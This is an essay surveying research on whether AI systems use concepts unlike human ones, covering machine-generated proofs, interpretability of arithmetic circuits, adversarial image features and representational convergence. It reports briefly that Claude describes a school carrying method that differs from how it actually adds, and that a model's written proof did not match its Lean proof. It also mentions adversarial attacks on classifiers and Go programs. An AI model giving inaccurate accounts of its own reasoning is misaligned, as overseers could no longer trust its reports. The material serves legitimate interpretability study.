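It is too early to say whether the proof contains a new concept. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts that Tao had expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Williams thinks the proof is too long, broad and rough to judge so far. But some specialists recognise much of its material. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Tao's first impression that it draws on much of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program,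 a network of theorems and conjectures linking number theory to other areas. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio had a similar impression, that it uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

How well people understand a proof also depends on how its authors presented it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three results from the same day by how "digested" they were. All three involved Alpöge and extensive use of AI. One, about equations of fluid flow, came with a human-readable proof, while the Riemann proof came only as Lean code. A result can therefore be undigested because nobody has written a good explanation yet, even if all its concepts are familiar.

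Human proofs can be hard to follow and assess too. On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written the draft without AI, in ordinary mathematical language. Torres reports that an expert had been reading it for months, yet within about eight hours several people had used AI models to identify problems in it.

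### What a proof reveals about the model

All these proofs use terms that people share with the models. A Lean proof can define new concepts only in terms of existing ones, so everything in it can be translated into human mathematics, though the translation may be too long to be useful. The 250,000 pages are a little like the milder version of Yudkowsky's worry in the first section, that an AI's concept can be translated faithfully but only at enormous length. But they translate a whole proof rather than a single concept, and Sernau's shorter version suggests that much of the length was avoidable.

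The models also learned from human mathematics, so it isn't surprising that their proofs use its vocabulary. This makes the proofs weak evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

A proof in familiar terms also doesn't show that the model found it using familiar concepts. Human mathematicians leave most of their false starts and mental pictures out of their papers, and a model's published proof may leave out even more. Before the Riemann proof, Claude had improved a related result by raising the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that lie on the critical line to 67.2 percent. Anthropic says this was an unintended by-product of a request to resolve the hypothesis itself. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed along the way and used 60 subordinate agents to vet its approaches. Some of its success may therefore have come from trying more ideas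 than a person could, just as some of a chess program's strength comes from calculating further.

A model's explanation might not match its proof either. When OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether equations for fluid flow can break down, it released both a written argument and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two do not match, according to Torres. Checking the Lean proof therefore doesn't confirm the written argument, and a reader who studied the written argument would not learn what Lean had verified.

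To find out which concepts a model used, researchers would have to examine its activations while it worked. For the Jacobian problem, they could look for activations that represent a linear polynomial multiplied by a quadratic one, then alter those activations and see whether the model still found the map. If it did, Tao's explanation would probably describe the result but not how the model found it. These experiments would be much harder than probing a chess network, because the models are far larger and their search for a proof can run to millions of tokens.

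Researchers could also look for added concepts in the proofs. In Sernau's edition of the Riemann proof, they could list the definitions that many later steps use, cross off those that match something in the literature, and measure how much longer the proof becomes without each remaining definition. A definition that greatly shortened the proof and that no mathematician recognised would be a good candidate for an added concept. Researchers could then teach it to number theorists and compare them with colleagues who had studied other parts of the proof.

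## At what level of ability do unfamiliar concepts appear?

Many of the systems described so far surpass people in one narrow field, and the models that write proofs learned from human mathematics. Researchers have also found several weak systems that may use concepts unlike ours. A single confirmed case would refute the reassuring claim that such concepts appear only once AI reaches general superhuman capability.

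### A small network that adds by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The network received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. It trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums and soon memorised those. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, it also got nearly all the others right.

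The researchers took the network apart and found that it treats numbers as angles. It turns a number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the sines and cosines of two such angles using

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

and the matching identity for sin(w(a + b)). Finally, it scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

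The same method works modulo 7, where each step is a seventh of a turn when k = 1. The cosines for 5 and 4 are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The identity gives the cosine of the sum as 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, which matches both 2 and 5. The sine of the sum is 0.97, which matches only 2, the correct answer to 5 + 4 modulo 7. At this frequency the wrong answers 1 and 3 still score 0.62 each, but when the scores for k = 1, 2 and 3 are added, the right answer gets 3 and every wrong one gets −0.5.

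The network trained to add modulo 113 relied on five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed those five, the network did no better than guessing, and when they removed all other frequencies instead, it improved slightly. This shows that the network uses the angles, which a probe alone could not show.

A network doesn't have to be superhuman to use an unfamiliar method. Some small networks add by rotation, which no person does, yet a schoolchild could do the same sums. The method uses familiar concepts, angles and sines, and people needed no new ones to understand it. *Assign and Add* (2026) found the rotation method again in a newly trained small model, so it is not limited to one experiment. Some of these small networks learn a second method, called "Pizza", which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes as unfamiliar but interpretable.

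### Mental arithmetic in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized language models that added numbers from 0 to 99 with 77 to 98 percent accuracy. Each model represents a number roughly as a point on a helix, a curve shaped like a spring. The distance along the helix gives the number's size, and the angles give its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Erasing the helix from the activations harmed addition about as much as erasing everything the model had stored about the number. The helix explained multiplication and division less well, so these models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

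Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the standard school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. Rough size and last digit are ordinary concepts, so this is an example of an unfamiliar method rather than unfamiliar concepts. It still shows that a model's account of its reasoning in human terms is poor evidence that it reasons that way.

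The language models' periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 also fit our decimal system, whereas the small network's frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 mean nothing in particular to people. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traces part of the addition in one of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B, to 28 neurons in a single layer. It reports that the model uses base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts such as months, where a circle of 12 would seem more natural. The language models seem to have learned from human text to divide up numbers as people do, even though they combine the parts in a way we don't.

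### Patterns in photographs that people cannot see

Image classifiers are harder to reconcile with the view that weak systems share our concepts. An *adversarial example* is a picture altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these errors come from patterns that help classify ordinary photographs.

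They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. If the two classes have labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* when

average of y · f(x) > 0

and *robust* when it remains useful after the most damaging change δ that stays within a small limit:

average of (lowest value of y · f(x + δ)) > 0

Ordinary training rewards features only for their usefulness, so it doesn't push a classifier to use ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

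To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture imperceptibly until a classifier put it in a different class, then changed the label to match. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog would now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures, which would all look mislabelled to a person, and it classified unaltered, correctly labelled photographs well. Only the faint alterations connected the training pictures to their new labels, so real photographs of cats must contain similar patterns.

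In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced this result but found that it doesn't explain every adversarial example. Some alterations fool one network but have little effect on others with the same design and training, because they exploit a blind spot in that network, not a pattern in the data. Blind spots were common among the weakest successful attacks, while stronger attacks mostly used real patterns. When the researchers slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured the pictures, ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95 percent of the time, but 86 percent of those designed to fool only one network went back to the correct label.

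It is less clear how unfamiliar the real patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these patterns are useful in general, since a model should be able to learn good representations from useful features alone.

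Another explanation is superposition, which Olah also suggested as a reason some networks are hard to read. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that all 1,000 attacks failed on a network with enough room for every feature. The two explanations may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that networks trained to resist attacks drop some features, which leaves fewer to pack in. In an artificial dataset where the researchers knew which features were fragile, the networks dropped exactly those.

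The invisible patterns are good candidates for added concepts because they are useful and people lack them. The classifier's "cat" is also an approximate concept, since it usually agrees with ours but fails on altered pictures. These classifiers only sorted photographs, so both kinds of divergence can appear without general superhuman ability.

### The cases side by side

| System | Ability compared with people | Scope | Human games, labels or text in training | Test | Divergence found | Could people understand it? |
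|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular-addition network | No better | Narrow | No | Taking the network apart | Unfamiliar method, familiar concepts | Yes |
| Language models adding | Similar or worse | General | Yes | Altering activations | Unfamiliar method, familiar concepts | Mostly |
| Image classifiers | Similar or worse | Narrow | Yes | Training on invisible patterns | Added patterns, approximate categories | Partly |
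| Orbit network | Worse than Newton's law | Narrow | No | Predicting forces | No sign of Newton's law | Partly |
| Double-pendulum program | Worse than textbook physics | Narrow | No | Comparing variables | Two of four variables unrecognised | Not individually |
| AlphaZero (chess) | Superhuman | Narrow | No | Probing, teaching | Mostly reweighted concepts | Partly |
| AlphaGo | Superhuman | Narrow | Yes | Studying its moves | Reweighted concept | Yes |
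| KataGo | Superhuman | Narrow | Hardly any | Adversarial policy | Approximate concept of safety | Yes, even beginners |
| Co-folding models | No person can do the task | Narrow | No | Altering binding pockets | Approximate concept of binding | Partly |
| Pleiades (genome model) | No person can do the task | Narrow | Diagnoses | Naming features | Reweighted concept | Yes |
| Models that write proofs | Beyond experts on some problems | General | Yes | Reading the proofs | No new concept established | Mostly |

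Some mismatch with human concepts appears at every level of ability, so ability is a poor guide to which systems have one. The kind of mismatch found is more closely related to how the system was tested. Researchers who attacked a system or altered its inputs found approximate concepts, while those who tried to learn from a system mostly found reweighted ones. KataGo may well have reweighted concepts too, and AlphaZero may have approximate ones that nobody has looked for.

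The two general systems diverge least from human concepts, but both learned from human text. None of these cases can show how a general system would represent the world if it had learned mostly from its own experience.

### What a game's rules hold fixed

There is still a good argument that the concepts of general superhuman systems will diverge from ours in a way that no game program's could. The rules of Go define a stone, a legal move, a capture and a win, and a program's search and training signal use these definitions. If people tell the program to win, "win" means what they intended. Only the concepts it develops between the position and the result, such as whether a group is safe, can diverge from ours.

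Nobody has written such rules for the world. People state their goals in terms of persons, harm, consent and death, and a general system has to learn where each of these begins and ends. Better knowledge can also split such a category. For most of history, a person was dead if either their heart or their brain had stopped. Once ventilators could keep the heart beating after the brain had failed, doctors and lawmakers had to decide which of the two counted as death. A system that understood minds and bodies far better than we do might find many more of our basic categories just as crude, and it would not necessarily learn from its training how we would want to redraw them.

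The argument is a good reason not to be reassured by the evidence from games. Even if every chess concept in AlphaZero were familiar, we would have learned little about whether a general system will keep the concept of a person. But the argument has two weaknesses as support for the original claim.

A network trained on a game doesn't necessarily represent what the game's rules define. Vafa and colleagues' Othello network, for example, often confused different boards with one another. The double-pendulum program had no predefined variables and produced two unfamiliar ones, although its ability was modest.

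Second, the argument depends on breadth and on the lack of fixed definitions, and neither requires superhuman ability. A general system that was worse than people at most things could also use different concepts from ours. Superhuman ability might matter more for the consequences, because people would find it harder to notice or correct the difference.

### Human-likeness against accuracy in image models

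According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, concepts become clearer as models approach roughly human level, then gradually become stranger. Olah's curve therefore differs from the claim about general capability. Nobody has measured the whole curve, but researchers have compared hundreds of image models with human and animal vision. Most of these models were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

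*Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) compares distances between networks' activations with people's judgements of similarity. The people had seen a small picture and two distorted copies of it, and had said which copy looked closer to the original. An untrained network scored 64.3, and even a perfect model could score only 73.9 because people disagree with one another.

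Across 722 networks, agreement with people rose with accuracy at first and then fell. The best scores came from networks that classified 20 to 40 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly. A six-layer network scored 69.1, an 18-layer network with 52 percent accuracy scored 68.5, and a more modern design with 66.3 percent accuracy scored 67.2. These differences are small, but the same rise and fall appeared when Kumar and colleagues changed only the depth, the width, the length of training or the penalty on large weights. They could not identify the cause.

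*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports a similar reversal in comparisons with monkeys' brains. As networks' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70 percent, their activations better predicted the responses of neurons in a region that helps to recognise objects. The best networks at that level explained roughly half the variation in those responses, and more accurate ones explained less. In a related comparison, EVA-02, a superhuman classifier from 2023, matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

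They also asked people to highlight the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object. A network trained to resist adversarial attacks agreed best with people. More accurate networks relied increasingly on other things, such as backgrounds and watermarks. Linsley and colleagues compared the accuracy of hundreds of networks with that of people. Only four networks exceeded people's accuracy and 111 matched it, so the decline can't have started because networks surpassed people.

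In other measurements, models' similarity to humans levels off instead of falling. Günther and Marelli (2023), in *The challenge of representation learning*, found that newer models predict human similarity judgements no better than models from 2014 and 2015 did. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that better-performing architectures were no better at matching people's choices in an odd-one-out task. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) argues for a decline, but acknowledges that larger models still capture many aspects of primate behaviour better.

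So vision studies give some support to the second drop in Olah's curve, but the drop depends on the measure and can begin well below human level. These studies also measure how closely models resemble human or monkey vision, not how easy they are to interpret. The two can differ greatly. The modular-addition network uses a method nothing like ours, yet people understand it almost completely. A commenter under *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* guesses that such networks are easy to interpret because their inputs are separate symbols, whereas image models first have to turn pixels into meaningful features.

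### Do models converge as they grow?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) predicts almost the opposite of Olah's second drop. It argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable, mainly because fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one. Special-purpose systems can rely on shortcuts, so the paper says they may not converge at all. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis made a similar point. Go and protein programs may therefore be poor guides to a general AI's concepts.

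Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks were more alike. They also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each item, they listed its ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted the overlap. If four of the ten appear on both lists, the score is 0.4. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, and they leave open whether that is a lot or a little.

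Later work suggests that much of this agreement is coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with more pictures for the models to choose neighbours from. The overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may choose the same picture of a car because there is no closer match. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Overlap between two vision models did not fall this way. Koepke and colleagues also found that the overlap between language and vision models, which had risen with language ability, levelled off in recent models.

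A model's size can inflate its similarity scores. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that wider networks look more alike by chance, and that deeper ones offer more layers from which to pick the best match. They estimated the score expected by chance by shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions, then corrected for it. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and one measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

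The correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* shows that adjusting for the choice of the best layer can remove a trend in overall similarity, so models may still be converging in this sense. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two groups of measures compare different properties, so the contrast between them is hard to attribute to scale alone. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), however, calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what the models are converging towards.

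Similar activations are also weak evidence of similar concepts. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models scored 0.864 for similarity, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Untrained models have learned nothing, so their similarity must come from their design. The trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to cover how models use their representations in tasks.

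When Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same features for smallness and for opposites became active. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. This is some evidence that larger models form more general concepts, but the models may have learned those concepts from the people who wrote their training text.

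### What causes the divergence

Ability, training data, objective, architecture and the rarity of the deciding cases could each explain part of the pattern. Most entries in the table differ in several of these factors at once, so we learn little about any one factor by comparing AlphaZero with a language model. A few experiments come close to changing only one factor.

The best evidence on ability comes from Kumar and colleagues' experiment, which varied the length of training while keeping the pictures, objective and architecture the same. As the network became more accurate, its agreement with people rose and then fell. But greater ability can also reduce the effects of a divergence. KataGo lost fewer games to ring attacks when the same network used more search. The effect of greater ability seems to depend on whether it comes from learning more patterns in training or from checking their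 consequences through search.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined how language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999, varying the training data and the architecture separately. In every model, the representations partly repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Even a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text has these periods. But the repetition doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read a number's last digit. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, probes scored 85 on a transformer and 78 on another modern design. They scored about 0 on an LSTM trained on the same text, although its repetition was stronger than the transformer's. Adding connections that let information skip past layers raised the LSTM's score above chance.

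Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer and changed only the text. They replaced every number with a random one, keeping each number as common as before but unrelated to its context. The periods remained, but the probe's score fell to chance. Two models can therefore look alike on one measure because of a simple property of their data, even if only one has a usable concept. The input also matters. Liu and colleagues found that longer histories moved their orbit networks from Newton's concepts towards Kepler's.

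The training objective also matters. To make a classifier resist attacks, Crawford and colleagues trained one network on pictures changed to contain mostly robust features. They trained another on the original pictures, but with the objective of classifying them correctly even after an attack. Against attacks of the same strength, the network trained on changed pictures was right 2.0 percent of the time, and the one trained with the new objective was right 61.6 percent of the time. Linsley and colleagues also describe training networks to focus on the parts of a picture that people had highlighted, which made the networks' activations better at predicting the monkeys' neurons. This method changes the data as well as the objective, since the network receives new information from people, but it still shows that some of the divergence comes from what developers choose to reward.

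Ju and colleagues added transformer blocks to a Go network and made it less vulnerable to the ring attack, which came close to isolating the effect of architecture. Tseng and colleagues' transformer program is a worse comparison because it also had far less training than KataGo.

Approximate concepts may arise mainly because some cases are rare in training, but no experiment so far has isolated this cause. Over the nine rounds of attack and defence, rings became much more common in KataGo's training, but they weren't very varied, and the network also trained for longer. Researchers could train identical networks on the same number of games, changing only the share of games with varied rings, from none to a tenth. They would then test each network on kinds of ring that none had seen. If the error shrank steadily as the share rose, rarity would be the main cause. That would also help to explain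 why ability is a poor guide to divergence. A system can improve greatly on ordinary cases, which determine nearly all of its score, while learning almost nothing about the rare ones where its concept differs from ours.
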